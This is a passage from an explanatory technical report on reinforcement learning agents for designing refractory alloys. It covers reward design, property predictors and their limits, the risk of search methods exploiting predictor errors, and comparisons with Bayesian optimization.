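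The 0.6 is also an estimate, and later experience will change it. If the reward comes only when the recipe is complete, the agent first learns the value of the last choice. In later episodes, that value feeds into the estimate for the choice before it, and so on back to the first element. The agent can therefore learn that a particular amount of niobium is a good first choice, even though adding it brought no immediate reward.

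For a small search, such as the 53,130 complete and partial recipes for five elements in 5% steps, a program can easily keep these values in a table. In 1% steps there are about 97 million recipes, and the agent would never visit most of them. Programmers therefore often train a neural network, called a deep Q-network, to estimate the values instead. Training the network on an alloy with 20% tungsten also changes its estimate for one with 21%. This improves the estimate if the two alloys behave alike, but worsens it if a property changes abruptly between them.

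The agent also has to explore. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it might settle on the first decent alloy and never try a better one. A common remedy is to take a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. ε usually starts high and falls as the estimates improve.

Variety matters after training too. An agent that always takes its top-rated action from the same starting point will produce the same recipe every time, so it is of little use to a laboratory that wants a batch of different alloys. Pan and colleagues avoided this repetition by choosing at random from the highest-rated actions. All 1,000 compounds they generated for each task were different.

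In Q-learning, a value-based method, the agent learns the value of each action and derives its policy from those values. Policy-based agents adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to high returns more likely, though many also learn values to help them do this. Policy-based agents are convenient for compositions because they can output any amount of an element, such as 13.8%, whereas a deep Q-network normally has to pick from a list of amounts.

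Yu and colleagues compared both kinds of agent on metallic glasses. A deep Q-network found a composition that met all the targets in 38.6% of its episodes, while four policy-based agents did so in between 40.9% and 45.3%. Random choices succeeded in 7.7%. These success rates are based on predicted properties, so they are only weak evidence of how well the agents would find real glasses that meet the targets. The difference between the two kinds is also too small to show which would suit refractory alloys better.

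### Illegal compositions

An agent that adds and subtracts elements can produce impossible recipes, such as one with −5% molybdenum. Yu and colleagues give these illegal steps the lowest rewards, between −1 and −0.5, with a milder penalty the longer the agent has kept going. The agents learned to avoid most of them. About 7% of random steps were illegal, compared with 2.7% for the trained deep Q-network and 0.5% for the best of the four policy-based agents. At 2.7%, the deep Q-network still took about three illegal steps in an episode of 128.

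A simpler method is to offer the agent only the amounts that still fit. If a recipe already adds up to 70%, the program can hide every action that adds more than 30%. This works because the program can check the 100% limit with arithmetic alone.

Chemical rules are harder to enforce. Pan and colleagues wanted compounds with balanced electric charges, so they trained a separate model to estimate whether an action would lead to a violation later. Among random compounds, 60% had balanced charges. The agent's share was above 80% on most tasks, but only 41% when it was looking for the most stable compounds.

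Metals have no such charges to balance. The nearest equivalent for a refractory alloy might be a rule against cracking during printing or forming a brittle phase, but nobody can check such a rule with simple arithmetic.

### An invented episode with five metals

The following example shows one episode for an alloy of niobium, molybdenum, tantalum, tungsten and titanium. The composition and scores are invented for illustration and do not come from Zhuang and Rielli's project. The agent sets the amounts of the first four metals one at a time, in steps of 5%, and titanium makes up the rest.

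| Decision | Recipe so far | Agent's choice | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | 40% niobium | 60% |
| 2 | Nb40 | 15% molybdenum | 45% |
| 3 | Nb40Mo15 | 10% tantalum | 35% |
| 4 | Nb40Mo15Ta10 | 5% tungsten | 30%, all titanium |

At the first decision the agent has 21 options, from 0 to 100% niobium. At the fourth it has eight, because tungsten can make up at most the remaining 35%. The first three choices bring no reward. The fourth completes the recipe, Nb40Mo15Ta10W5Ti30, and the predictor gives it an overall score of 0.62.

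Suppose the agent had rated 15% tungsten at 0.55 and 5% tungsten at 0.50, and chose 5% only because it was exploring. The episode is over, so there is no future value to add, and the new value for 5% tungsten is 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.62 − 0.50) = 0.512. The agent still rates 15% tungsten higher. If that rating stays at 0.55, the agent has to try 5% tungsten six times in total before its value exceeds 0.55. Until then, these trials do not change the value of the earlier tantalum choice, because the formula uses only the highest value among the next options.

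A higher learning rate would speed this up. With a table of values, the rate for the last step could safely be 1, because the predictor always gives the same recipe the same score. With a neural network, however, a large correction to one estimate can make others less accurate.

The agent's early choices also limit its later ones. This alloy's density, estimated by averaging the volumes of the pure metals, is about 8.9 g/cm³, just under the limit of 9 that Gao and colleagues set for turbine blades. With 10% tungsten and 25% titanium, it would be about 9.6. So once the agent has chosen the first three amounts, only two of its eight options for tungsten, 0 and 5%, keep the density within the limit. A good agent would learn to anticipate this when choosing the amount of tantalum.

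The score of 0.62 is only as reliable as the predictor. When Yu and colleagues made some of their metallic glasses, the measured yield strengths differed from the predictions by 4.9% on average. Their predictions of plastic strain, which is how far the glass deforms permanently before it breaks, were much less accurate. As iron went from 0 to 10%, the predicted strain rose from 11.2% to 18.8%, so an agent rewarded for predicted ductility would have kept adding iron. But the measured strain peaked at 10.2% with 2% iron and then fell to 4.6%.

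### An alloy found this way

In *Compositional design of multicomponent alloys using reinforcement learning*, Xian and colleagues (2024) put an agent into a closed loop with a laboratory, where people made and measured the alloys by hand. They were looking for a phase-change alloy with the largest possible transformation enthalpy, which is the heat the metal absorbs or releases when its crystal structure changes at a certain temperature. They had data on 112 alloys and more than 2 × 10⁸ candidates to choose from.

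Lookman, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Materials Informatics*, describe an agent that starts from a single element and replaces part of it with others, one at a time, until it has set the amount of each. The reward for each step depends on how much the predicted result improves. A neural network estimates the value of each action, as in a deep Q-network.

Xian and colleagues found that the agent trained more efficiently when its reward took account of the predictor's uncertainty. One such reward is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate should beat the best alloy so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. If the predictor's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, it equals

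σ[φ(z) + zΦ(z)],

where z is the predicted gain over the best alloy divided by σ, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve.

In a made-up example, the best known alloy releases 35 joules per gram (J/g). One candidate has a predicted value of 35.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives an expected improvement of about 0.5. Another has a predicted value of 34 with a standard deviation of 4, which gives about 1.1. The second candidate will probably fall short of the best known alloy, but it is more likely than the first to exceed it by a wide margin. Rewarding expected improvement therefore steers the agent toward alloys whose predicted values are uncertain, where a laboratory test is most informative.

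The team also pretrained the agent on the existing experimental results. The pretrained agent visited compositions with high predicted enthalpy more often than one that started from scratch. Yu and colleagues used existing data in a related way. They treated the difference between each pair of known alloys as an action, so n alloys give n(n − 1) transitions, which would be 12,432 for 112 alloys. Without these extra transitions, the success rate of their full program fell from 50.3% to 47.6%. The benefit may have been modest because the transitions contain no new measurements.

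As Xian and colleagues fed in new laboratory results, the agent's proposals moved further from the original 112 alloys. The agent ended up with Ti27.2Ni47Hf13.8Zr12, which has a transformation enthalpy of −37.1 J/g, or −39.0 after further calibration. The minus sign means that the alloy releases heat. The 2024 paper calls this the highest value among alloys based on titanium and nickel, while Lookman and colleagues call it one of the highest.

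This is a real alloy with a measured result, so the method can work outside a simulation. But the alloy is not heat-resistant, and the result is not evidence about strength or oxidation above 1,000 °C. Transformation enthalpy is a convenient target because a laboratory can measure it on a small piece of metal in one heating and cooling cycle, while a creep test can take hundreds of hours. The agent also had only one property to improve, whereas Zhuang and Rielli want to balance five criteria.

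A later study by Xian, Ding and colleagues, *Unlocking the Black Box beyond Bayesian Global Optimization for Materials Design*, gives an idea of how much experience such an agent needs. They tested agents on high-entropy alloys with up to ten elements, varied in steps of 0.1%. Without limits on individual elements, that would allow about 3 × 10²¹ compositions. In place of laboratory experiments, they used neural networks trained on 501 alloys, probably the same collection that Zhuang's group used for its strength predictors.

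Each agent needed 300 random transitions, or steps in a recipe, before it could start to learn effectively. A step does not necessarily produce a new alloy. But if every step required its own laboratory test, the random start alone would take 300 tests, about six times the number of alloys (48) that Mulukutla and colleagues made in their whole campaign.

### "Rewarded" and "discarded"

Zhuang and Rielli's words "rewarded" and "discarded" could also describe an evolutionary search, which has no states, actions or returns. An evolutionary program scores a population of recipes, drops the worst, and makes new ones by mixing and slightly altering the survivors, so the recipes improve over many generations.

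A reinforcement learning agent learns from bad alloys as well as good ones, because a low reward reduces the value the agent assigns to the steps that led there. Deep Q-networks usually store past transitions, good and bad, and train on them repeatedly. Mulukutla and colleagues make a similar point about laboratory work, where a model can still learn from a weak alloy but not from an experiment that yields no measurement.

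Since the project's title names reinforcement learning, the wording is probably just a simplification for general readers.

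## How a candidate is scored before it is made

The agent in a project like Zhuang and Rielli's learns almost entirely from predictors. If a predictor overestimates the benefit of tungsten, the agent will learn to add tungsten, and longer training will only make it do so more consistently. Its proposals can therefore be no more reliable than the predictors and the measurements used to build them.

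Each of the five criteria needs its own predictor. Density and the cost of raw materials follow almost directly from the composition. Predicting strength at high temperature requires a model fitted to experiments, and oxidation is harder to predict than strength. Printability depends on the printer's settings as well as the composition. But a designer has to predict an alloy's phases first, because a strength predictor for single-phase alloys is of little use for an alloy full of brittle compounds.

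### Which phases will form

At a given temperature, the stable phase or mixture of phases is the one with the lowest Gibbs energy,

G = H − TS,

where H is the enthalpy, which mostly reflects how strongly the atoms bond, T is the absolute temperature and S is the entropy. Random mixing raises the entropy, so it becomes more favorable as the metal gets hotter. For five metals in equal parts, ideal mixing lowers G by about 4 kilojoules per mole at room temperature and about 20 at 1,227 °C. An alloy that is a single phase in a furnace may therefore separate into several phases at lower temperatures, if its atoms can still move.

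The standard tool for these calculations is CALPHAD, short for "calculation of phase diagrams". Researchers fit a formula for each phase's Gibbs energy to measurements, most of them on alloys of two or three elements. Software then combines the formulas to estimate how alloys with more elements will behave.

The CALPHAD databases have gaps. *Composition design of refractory compositionally complex alloys using machine learning models* (Liang, Lass and colleagues, 2026) covers alloys of titanium, vanadium, chromium, zirconium, niobium, molybdenum, hafnium, tantalum and tungsten. Varying the proportions of these nine metals in steps of 10% gives 43,425 alloys with three or more elements. The CALPHAD database had no data on the body-centered cubic phase for 277 of the 3,024 three-metal compositions. It covered only 10 of the 72 possible two-metal Laves phases, which are hard, brittle compounds.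 It covered none of the B2 phases, in which two kinds of atom occupy fixed positions in a cubic crystal.

Liang and colleagues filled the gaps for these compounds with density functional theory (DFT), which estimates energies from quantum mechanics. For alloys of four or more metals, they took a weighted average over the three-metal alloys contained in each one.

DFT and CALPHAD do not always agree. For pure tungsten, DFT puts the energy gap between two crystal structures at 0.54 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and CALPHAD puts it at 0.15. Errors partly cancel when both energies in a comparison come from the same method, but some alloys pass the stability test by very little. Liang and colleagues count TiCrNbTaW as stable against a B2 phase by only 0.003 eV per atom, which is weak evidence that the phase won't form. They calculated stability at room temperature, so an alloy could behave differently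 at the temperature of a turbine.

CALPHAD is too slow for an agent that needs millions of scores, so some groups train neural networks to predict its results. Shargh, Stiles and El-Awady (2024), in *Temperature-Dependent Discovery of BCC Refractory Multiprincipal Element Alloys*, trained one on about 345,000 CALPHAD results for alloys of seven elements at various temperatures. The network is about 100 times faster than CALPHAD, and in 90% of test cases it predicted the shares of all eight phases to within 0.07.

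The same team extended the method to nine elements in *Uncertainty-aware phase fraction prediction and active-learning-guided out-of-domain discovery* (Shargh, Stiles and El-Awady, 2026). The new network's predictions had an R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, between 0.89 and 0.99, depending on the phase. These figures measure agreement with CALPHAD, so a network could score well and still reproduce CALPHAD's errors. Neither network covers tungsten, molybdenum or tantalum, but training a new one for those metals would take only computer time, at least where the databases are good enough.

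### Strength at high temperature

Maresca and Curtin's theory of edge dislocations gives an alloy's strength at absolute zero, σ₀, and the energy barrier ΔE that heat must overcome. Once heat has removed more than half of the strength, the rest is

σ = σ₀ exp[−(kT / 0.55ΔE) ln(ε̇₀/ε̇)],

where k is Boltzmann's constant, ε̇ is the rate at which the test deforms the metal and ε̇₀ is a reference rate. With the rates that Liang and colleagues use, the logarithm is about 16. At 1,500 K (1,227 °C), a barrier of 2 eV leaves 15% of the original strength and a barrier of 3 eV leaves 28%. A moderate error in the barrier therefore becomes a large error in the strength of hot metal.

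Machine learning can correct some of the theory's errors by fitting experiments directly. In *Machine-Learning-Based Intelligent Framework for Discovering Refractory High-Entropy Alloys*, Giles, Sengupta and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 284 measured strengths. They tested it by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the data and predicting it from the rest. The average error was 118 MPa, compared with 683 MPa for a theory by Varvenne and Curtin. Liang and colleagues attribute the 683 MPa error to Maresca and Curtin's theory, but Giles and colleagues do not test that theory in the 2021 version of their paper.

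The two approaches also work together. *Data-driven exploration of the strength-ductility synergy in refractory high-entropy alloys* (2026) combines dislocation theory with machine learning to predict strength at high temperature for every mixture of niobium, molybdenum, tantalum and tungsten. It finds that adding niobium and tungsten can make the alloy stronger than the equal-parts version. But extra tungsten also makes it heavier, and Kumar and colleagues found that NbMoTaW, the alloy of these four metals, is extremely weak in tension. A dislocation model does not predict that weakness, because the cracks followed oxide at the boundaries between crystals.

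### An R² of 0.98

Liang and colleagues report the most impressive accuracy figure, an R² of 0.98 for their model of strength from 0 to 2,000 K (1,727 °C). They used only published measurements made in compression, because there were few in tension, and averaged over different grain sizes and ways of making each alloy. This left 530 values for 228 compositions, and only six of those values came from tests above 1,500 K.

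To add data at high temperatures, the team fitted Maresca and Curtin's formula to measurements of alloys tested at several temperatures, then extended the curves up to 2,000 K. This added 98 calculated values, for a total of 628. Two of the model's seven inputs, σ₀ and ΔE, also come from the same theory. At the highest temperatures, much of the model's score therefore comes from reproducing a formula that its designers had already built in.

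R² is also a forgiving measure here. It equals

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is each strength in the dataset, ŷ is the prediction for it and ȳ is the average of all the strengths. The denominator is large if the strengths vary a lot, and they do when some samples are freezing cold and others are close to melting. Any model that captures how metals soften with heat will get a fairly high R², even if it is poor at ranking different alloys at the same temperature, which is what an agent needs.

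Liang and colleagues trained the model 20 times and kept the version with the highest R², which favors a lucky split of the data. They appear to have calculated R² on all 628 values, including those used for training. Many alloys also appear in the data at several temperatures. If the split was random, the training data would often have included the strength of a test alloy at a neighboring temperature.

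The chosen model's average error is 54 MPa, smaller than the usual disagreement between laboratories. Giles, Shortt and colleagues (2023), in *Yield Strength-Plasticity Trade-off and Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-learning-based Design*, found a median standard deviation of 148 MPa in results for alloys that more than one group had tested under the same listed conditions. If such differences follow a bell curve, even a perfect prediction of an alloy's average strength would miss a single new measurement by about 120 MPa on average. Liang and colleagues' averaging removes some of this scatter from the data, but a laboratory's measurement of a new alloy will still include it.

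The 0.98 means that the model closely fits the known compressive strengths, including how they fall with temperature, so the model is useful for discarding weak alloys. It does not show that the model can predict the strength of an unfamiliar alloy at 2,000 K to within 54 MPa, and it does not apply to tensile strength or to printed metal.

Melting temperature matters too, because the model's most important input is the ratio of the test temperature to the melting point. Liang and colleagues estimate an alloy's melting point by averaging those of its elements, with an error of about 6%, or 150 K for an alloy that melts at 2,500 K. *Physically Consistent Machine Learning for Melting Temperature Prediction of Refractory High-Entropy Alloys* (2026) presents a trained model instead, but leaves estimates of its uncertainty to future work.

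### Oxidation

Oxidation predictors usually estimate how much mass a sample gains per square centimeter as it takes up oxygen. *Machine learning descriptors for predicting the high temperature oxidation* (Bejjipurapu, Strachan and colleagues, Purdue University, 2025) started from 408 published measurements on 145 compositions, only 77 of which had suitable data between 900 and 1,000 °C.

Earlier models mostly used the properties of the metal, and the Purdue team added those of the oxides that should form on it. They calculated the oxide layers and chose the first one with more than 30% oxide by volume, because separate oxide particles tend to grow together into a continuous layer at about that share. They described this layer with 11 numbers, including how much space the oxides take up, how easily they evaporate, and whether they include the protective oxides of aluminum, chromium or silicon.

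The new inputs improved the predictions, but the average error on test data was still 5.78 milligrams per square centimeter (mg/cm²) after 24 hours. In later work, the team's target for a good alloy was a gain of less than 1 mg/cm². This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because gains in the dataset span three orders of magnitude and the worst alloys probably account for much of the average error. Such a predictor can probably identify alloys that would crumble, but it can't reliably distinguish a good alloy from an excellent one.

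Mass gain can also be misleading. Molybdenum's oxide evaporates, so a sample may take up oxygen and lose metal while its weight hardly changes. An agent rewarded for small mass changes could learn to favor such alloys.

Bejjipurapu, Karumuri and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning Discovery of High Temperature Oxidation Resistant Refractory Complex Concentrated Alloys*, tested a similar predictor. They started with data on 81 alloys and used Bayesian optimization to choose six batches of five. The first batch performed poorly, with mass gains above 30 mg/cm² and in two cases above 90, partly because the search was deliberately exploratory. After learning from the early failures, the predictor found two alloys with mass gains below 1 mg/cm², close to the predicted values.

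Those two alloys, Al30Mo5Ti15Cr50 and Al40Mo5Ti30Cr25, contain only 5% molybdenum and no tungsten, niobium or tantalum. Bejjipurapu and colleagues suggest them for the layer that bonds a ceramic coating to an engine part, which seems sensible. But an agent that gives too much weight to oxidation resistance could also move toward an alloy like these, which would protect a part well but might not carry its load. The alloys were tested for 24 hours at 1,000 °C, far milder conditions than the 100 hours at 1,700 °C that Gao and colleagues require of coated turbine alloys.

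### Density and cost

Density is the easiest property to predict. Atoms take up roughly the same volume in an alloy as in the pure metal, so a simple mixing rule works well:

density = Σ xᵢMᵢ / Σ xᵢVᵢ,

where xᵢ is the atomic share of element i, Mᵢ its mass per mole and Vᵢ its volume per mole. By such a rule, Giles and colleagues estimate that AlMoTaTiZr has a density of 8.1 g/cm³, compared with 10.3 for a similar alloy with hafnium in place of aluminum.

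The cost of raw materials per kilogram is Σ wᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ is each element's share by weight and pᵢ its price per kilogram. The formula is exact, but the prices used in it may be wrong. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Refractory Alloy Design* (Ayirizia, K C and Muñoz San Martín, 2026) gives the price of rhenium as more than $1,000 an ounce (over $30,000 a kilogram) in one passage and about $2,500 a kilogram in another. The paper's top candidate, MoReW, is about 40% rhenium by weight, so the rhenium in one kilogram of it would cost either more than $12,000 or about $1,000. A cost score also has to include the cost of making the powder, which no mixing rule covers.

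### The data behind the predictors

The company Citrine Informatics published one of the main sources of experimental data. Giles and colleagues counted 1,524 compositions of alloys with several main elements in it, of which 791 contain refractory metals. Only 525 of those have a measured compressive strength. For plasticity, or permanent strain before breaking, the team had to collect data from published papers and found 116 measurements at room temperature.

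| Predictor | Training data | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Phases (Shargh and colleagues, 2024) | About 345,000 results | Calculated, not measured |
| Strength (Liang and colleagues) | 530 measurements, 98 extrapolated values | Compression only, six measurements above 1,500 K |
| Plasticity (Giles and colleagues, 2023) | 116 measurements | Compression at room temperature only |
| Oxidation (Bejjipurapu and colleagues) | 77 compositions | 24 hours at 900–1,000 °C |

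These datasets are poorly suited to showing how printed parts behave above 1,000 °C, which Zhuang and Rielli want to know. Because Liang and colleagues averaged over production methods, their model would predict the same strength for printed and cast samples of the same alloy. *A critical review on additive manufacturing of refractory alloys* (2026) also treats scarce data as a central obstacle to qualifying printed refractory alloys for use.

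More data of the same kind may not help much. When Giles and colleagues added 178 newer strength measurements to their training data, the error hardly changed. They attribute most of the error to scatter between experiments, some of which comes from differences in annealing or cooling that the database does not record. A smaller set of samples, all made and tested the same way in one laboratory, could therefore be more useful than its size suggests, and UNSW is in a good position to produce one.

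Language models can collect published results much faster than people. In *Automated Extraction of Multicomponent Alloy Data Using Large Language Models* (Sundaram, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a team at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras processed 10,829 articles and extracted 148,069 records from tables, of which 102,134 were usable after cleaning.

In a check against a hand-made dataset covering many kinds of properties, 98% of the records the program extracted were correct, but it missed about a fifth of those it should have found. It did better on mechanical properties. Some errors came from papers that gave compositions by weight instead of by atoms, and confusing the two matters a great deal for refractory alloys. The team used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, so newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

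But a program can only extract results from tests that someone has run. The most common metals in Sundaram and colleagues' database are titanium, chromium, iron, cobalt, nickel and aluminum. When they looked for alloys with a recorded yield strength and density, made of elements for which they had sustainability data, they found only 262. An agent that has to balance five criteria may find very few alloys for which anyone has measured all five.

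Predictors are also less accurate for elements missing from their training data. Shargh and colleagues trained their 2026 network only on alloys without titanium and then tested it on alloys with titanium. It did poorly, even though both datasets came from the same CALPHAD software and had no experimental scatter.

A team led by the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology tried to fill such gaps with knowledge from published research. JST's *JAIST and partners develop AI system for materials exploration using expert knowledge* (2026) describes how they asked four language models which elements could replace one another in an alloy. They combined the answers with materials databases, giving more weight to the sources that best fitted the known data. The system was 86–92% accurate on alloys containing elements absent from its training data. This is encouraging for predicting which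 alloys will form, but it does not show that the approach can predict strength or oxidation.

### Uncertainty and physical rules

A useful predictor should indicate how far off its estimate might be. One common method is to train many models on different samples of the data and see how much their predictions differ. Averaging their predictions also reduces error. In Giles and colleagues' 2023 study, it lowered the root-mean-square error in strength from about 202 to 187 MPa.

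The 2026 network by Shargh and colleagues instead predicts a range of possible values directly. For one alloy of titanium, aluminum, vanadium, niobium and cobalt, CALPHAD gave a body-centered cubic share of 0.91. Using 41 inputs, the network predicted 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Using only the five most important, it predicted 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The second estimate was less accurate, and its larger standard deviation correctly reflected that.

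Ayirizia and colleagues use quantile regression, which trains separate models to predict the low end, middle and high end of the range of likely results. The high-end model predicts a value that the true result should stay below 95% of the time. To train it, they penalize predictions that are too low 19 times as heavily as those that are too high by the same amount, which pushes its predictions toward the top of the range. The low-end model predicts a value that the true result should fall below only 5% of the time, so the result should lie between the two predictions 90% of the time.

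The researchers trained these models on DFT calculations for 334 alloys and tested them on another 59. The 90% intervals contained between 78% and 90% of the true values, depending on the property. The average was 83%, so about 17% of the true values fell outside the intervals, rather than the expected 10%.

Their method is "physics-informed" in a fairly weak sense. A cubic crystal is mechanically stable only if its elastic constants, which measure its stiffness in different directions, satisfy three inequalities:

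C₁₁ − C₁₂ > 0, C₄₄ > 0 and C₁₁ + 2C₁₂ > 0.

All 59 test predictions satisfied these rules. The program did not enforce them during training; Ayirizia and colleagues checked them afterwards. Every alloy in the dataset was already stable, so few predictions were likely to fail.

The models' accuracy is also uncertain. For C₄₄, the constant the team uses to rank its best alloys, the paper reports an R² of 0.89 on the test set, 0.93 in one cross-validation and 0.48 in another. The models also predict stiffness only at absolute zero, and a very stiff alloy need not be especially strong. MoReW, the top candidate, has a measured yield strength of only 555 MPa at room temperature.

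### Turning several criteria into one reward

The simplest way to combine several criteria into one reward is to convert each property to a score between 0 and 1 and add the scores with weights:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

In the following invented example, the strength score rises from 0 at 300 MPa to 1 at 600 MPa. The oxidation score rises from 0 for a mass gain of 20 mg/cm² to 1 for no gain.

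| Alloy | Hot strength (MPa) | Mass gain (mg/cm²) | Reward, equal weights | Reward, 80% strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 600 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Y | 450 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Z | 420 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

With equal weights, alloy Y scores highest. If strength counts for 80% of the total, alloy X scores highest, even though its oxidation score is the worst possible. A weighted sum always lets a good property make up for a bad one, but even a strong engine part is useless if it burns away.

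Thresholds prevent this. A rule that no alloy may gain more than 5 mg/cm² excludes alloy X. Liang and colleagues used thresholds to screen the 420 possible equal-part alloys of three or more of their nine metals. To pass, an alloy had to contain niobium and titanium, form a stable body-centered cubic phase, have atoms of fairly similar volume, and compress by more than 15% before breaking. It also had to reach at least 80% of the highest predicted strength at 1,500 K. Five alloys passed, and the strongest, TiZrNbMoTaW, had a predicted strength of 763 MPa.

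Their list of thresholds had no limit on density. By the mixing rule, the five alloys have densities of about 10.6 to 12.1 g/cm³, so all of them would exceed the limit of 9 g/cm³ that Gao and colleagues set for turbine blades.

Thresholds can also slow learning. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for an alloy that passes every test and 0 otherwise, it gets nothing for one that misses by 1 MPa. About 99% of the alloys in Liang and colleagues' screen would have scored 0. A designer can give partial credit for near misses, but then has to decide how much to deduct for each kind of shortfall, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

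Another option is to keep the whole set of best trade-offs, known as the Pareto front. An alloy drops out only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In the example, Y beats Z on both properties, so Z drops out. X and Y stay, and an engineer can choose between them later. A programmer can train several agents with different weights to look for such a set.

*High-Throughput Exploration of Refractory High-Entropy Alloys for Strength and Plasticity* (2025) shows why this could be useful. It covers more than 100,000 refractory compositions, with an average predicted strength of 656 MPa at 1,000 °C. Stronger compositions tended to have lower plasticity at room temperature, so there was no single best alloy. But with five criteria instead of two, a very large share of candidates can end up in the set, because a candidate is excluded only if another beats it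 on all five. The laboratory would still need a way to choose which to print.

Leaving out a criterion can be worse than weighting it badly. Giles and colleagues' 2021 method searched for strength alone, and their work led to AlMoTaTiZr and a modified version of it. When they made both alloys for the 2023 paper, the measured strengths fell within the strength model's range of uncertainty, but both were extremely brittle, with a plasticity below 1%. A second model, trained on plasticity, correctly classed both as brittle. If the original search had included that model, it would probably have avoided them.

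### Exploiting the predictor's errors

A candidate can get a high score because it is a good alloy or because the predictor overrates it. An agent searching for high scores does not distinguish between these cases. The more alloys it tries, the more likely it is to find one that the predictor badly overrates.

Suppose 10,000 alloys all have a true strength of 500 MPa, and a predictor makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 100 MPa. The highest prediction will typically be about 885 MPa, compared with about 750 MPa if there were only 100 alloys. The agent would rate the alloy with the highest prediction as exceptional, although it is no stronger than the rest. Real errors are less independent, since a predictor tends to be wrong in the same direction about similar alloys. An agent can therefore learn which kinds of alloy the predictor overrates and keep proposing them.

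The problem affects every method that searches for high predictions. In their 2021 paper, Giles and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search, to look for compositions stronger at 1,000 °C than a known strong alloy. The best new composition had a predicted strength of 848 MPa, about 100 MPa more than the original. Since the model's average error was 118 MPa, the improvement might not have been real.

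In Yu and colleagues' metallic glasses, for example, predicted ductility kept rising with iron content after measured ductility had begun to fall. Nobody appears to have measured how often reinforcement learning agents exploit such errors when designing refractory alloys. But there is little reason to expect these alloys to be an exception, because their predictors are trained on so few measurements.

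One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted value:

score = μ − kσ,

where μ is the prediction, σ its standard deviation and k the strength of the penalty. Suppose alloy A has a predicted strength of 500 ± 40 MPa and alloy B one of 560 ± 150 MPa. Without a penalty, B ranks higher. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 460 for A and 410 for B, so A now ranks higher. The order changes once k exceeds about 0.55.

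Whether A is the better choice depends on what the designer needs. If the errors follow a bell curve and the alloy must reach 400 MPa, A has a 99% chance of doing so and B has an 86% chance. If it must reach 600 MPa, A has less than a 1% chance and B has about a 39% chance. A cautious score makes sense when the laboratory needs an alloy that will work. When it can tolerate some failures to learn more, it may do better to reward uncertainty, as Xian and colleagues did in their search for phase-change alloys.

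Shargh and colleagues (2026) compared the two strategies using a network first trained on alloys without titanium. In each round, the network chose 500 titanium-containing alloys that it predicted would be body-centered cubic, then learned from the CALPHAD results for them. From the fourth round on, one version chose the candidates it was most certain about, and another chose those it was least certain about. The body-centered cubic fraction rose to about 0.9 among the alloys chosen by the first version, compared with about 0.6 for the second.

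But the cautious version kept choosing alloys it could already predict well. Among the remaining titanium alloys, it still identified only about 30% of the body-centered cubic ones, while the exploring version steadily improved. A strong penalty can therefore make a program's proposals more reliable while causing it to miss most of the good alloys.

The penalty also depends on a trustworthy estimate of uncertainty, which is hardest to get for alloys unlike those in the training data, where the agent needs it most. Shargh and colleagues ignored the network's uncertainty for the first three rounds because it had not yet been trained on enough titanium alloys to estimate its error reliably. Ayirizia and colleagues' uncertainty intervals were too narrow even for alloys similar to those in their training data.

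Some errors do not show up as uncertainty. If every model in a group was trained on compression tests, they may all predict that NbMoTaW is very strong, and their agreement will look like confidence. A penalty will not lower the alloy's score, however large k is. A designer could keep the agent close to compositions that people have already tested, or check its highest-scoring alloys with a predictor trained on different data. But only a tension test would reveal the weakness that Kumar and colleagues found.

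## Whether reinforcement learning beats other search methods

Every search method can exploit a predictor's errors, so a reinforcement learning agent is worth using only if it searches better than simpler methods or needs fewer experiments. Wasted trials do little harm when a program can score millions of alloys on a fast predictor, but they matter a great deal in a laboratory, where every alloy takes powder and days of work.

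Reinforcement learning offers no advantage in a search small enough for a computer to score every alloy recipe. The case for using it therefore depends on searches with more elements, slower predictors or direct laboratory feedback.

### Bayesian optimization and genetic algorithms

Bayesian optimization starts from a few measured alloys and fits a predictor that gives both a value and an uncertainty for every untested recipe. It picks the most worthwhile recipe, a laboratory tests it, and the program refits the predictor. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, describe the usual predictor, a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes have similar properties. One common formula for how closely two recipes' properties are related is

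correlation = exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the recipes and ℓ is the length scale, which the program normally estimates from the data. If ℓ is 10 percentage points, two recipes 5 points apart have a correlation of 0.88, and two recipes 30 points apart have one of 0.01. A measurement then says a lot about nearby recipes and almost nothing about distant ones.

Bayesian optimization usually picks the next experiment by expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe should beat the best result so far. Xian's group used the same measure to reward its reinforcement learning agent in the search for a phase-change alloy, so the agent was partly a new way of carrying out Bayesian optimization.

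Bayesian optimization has a good record with real metals. Lookman and colleagues describe a 2016 search through about 800,000 compositions for a nickel-titanium alloy that changes its crystal structure at nearly the same temperature on heating and cooling. It found one with a difference of only 1.84 °C. *Bgolearn* (2026) describes a search for hard alloys of aluminum, cobalt, chromium, copper, iron and nickel. Its predictor had an R² of only 0.62 in cross-validation, but it led to an alloy with a Vickers hardness above 1,000, while no alloy in the earlier data had reached 800. This shows that a mediocre predictor can be good enough to find an excellent alloy, although the case is a favorable one because hardness is far easier to measure than creep.

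The method also has weaknesses, since it usually plans only one experiment ahead and has no clear stopping point. In one hardness search that Lookman and colleagues review, the best alloy came in the fourth round but expected improvement peaked around the fifth, so a laboratory that waited for the peak would have run extra experiments without finding a better alloy.

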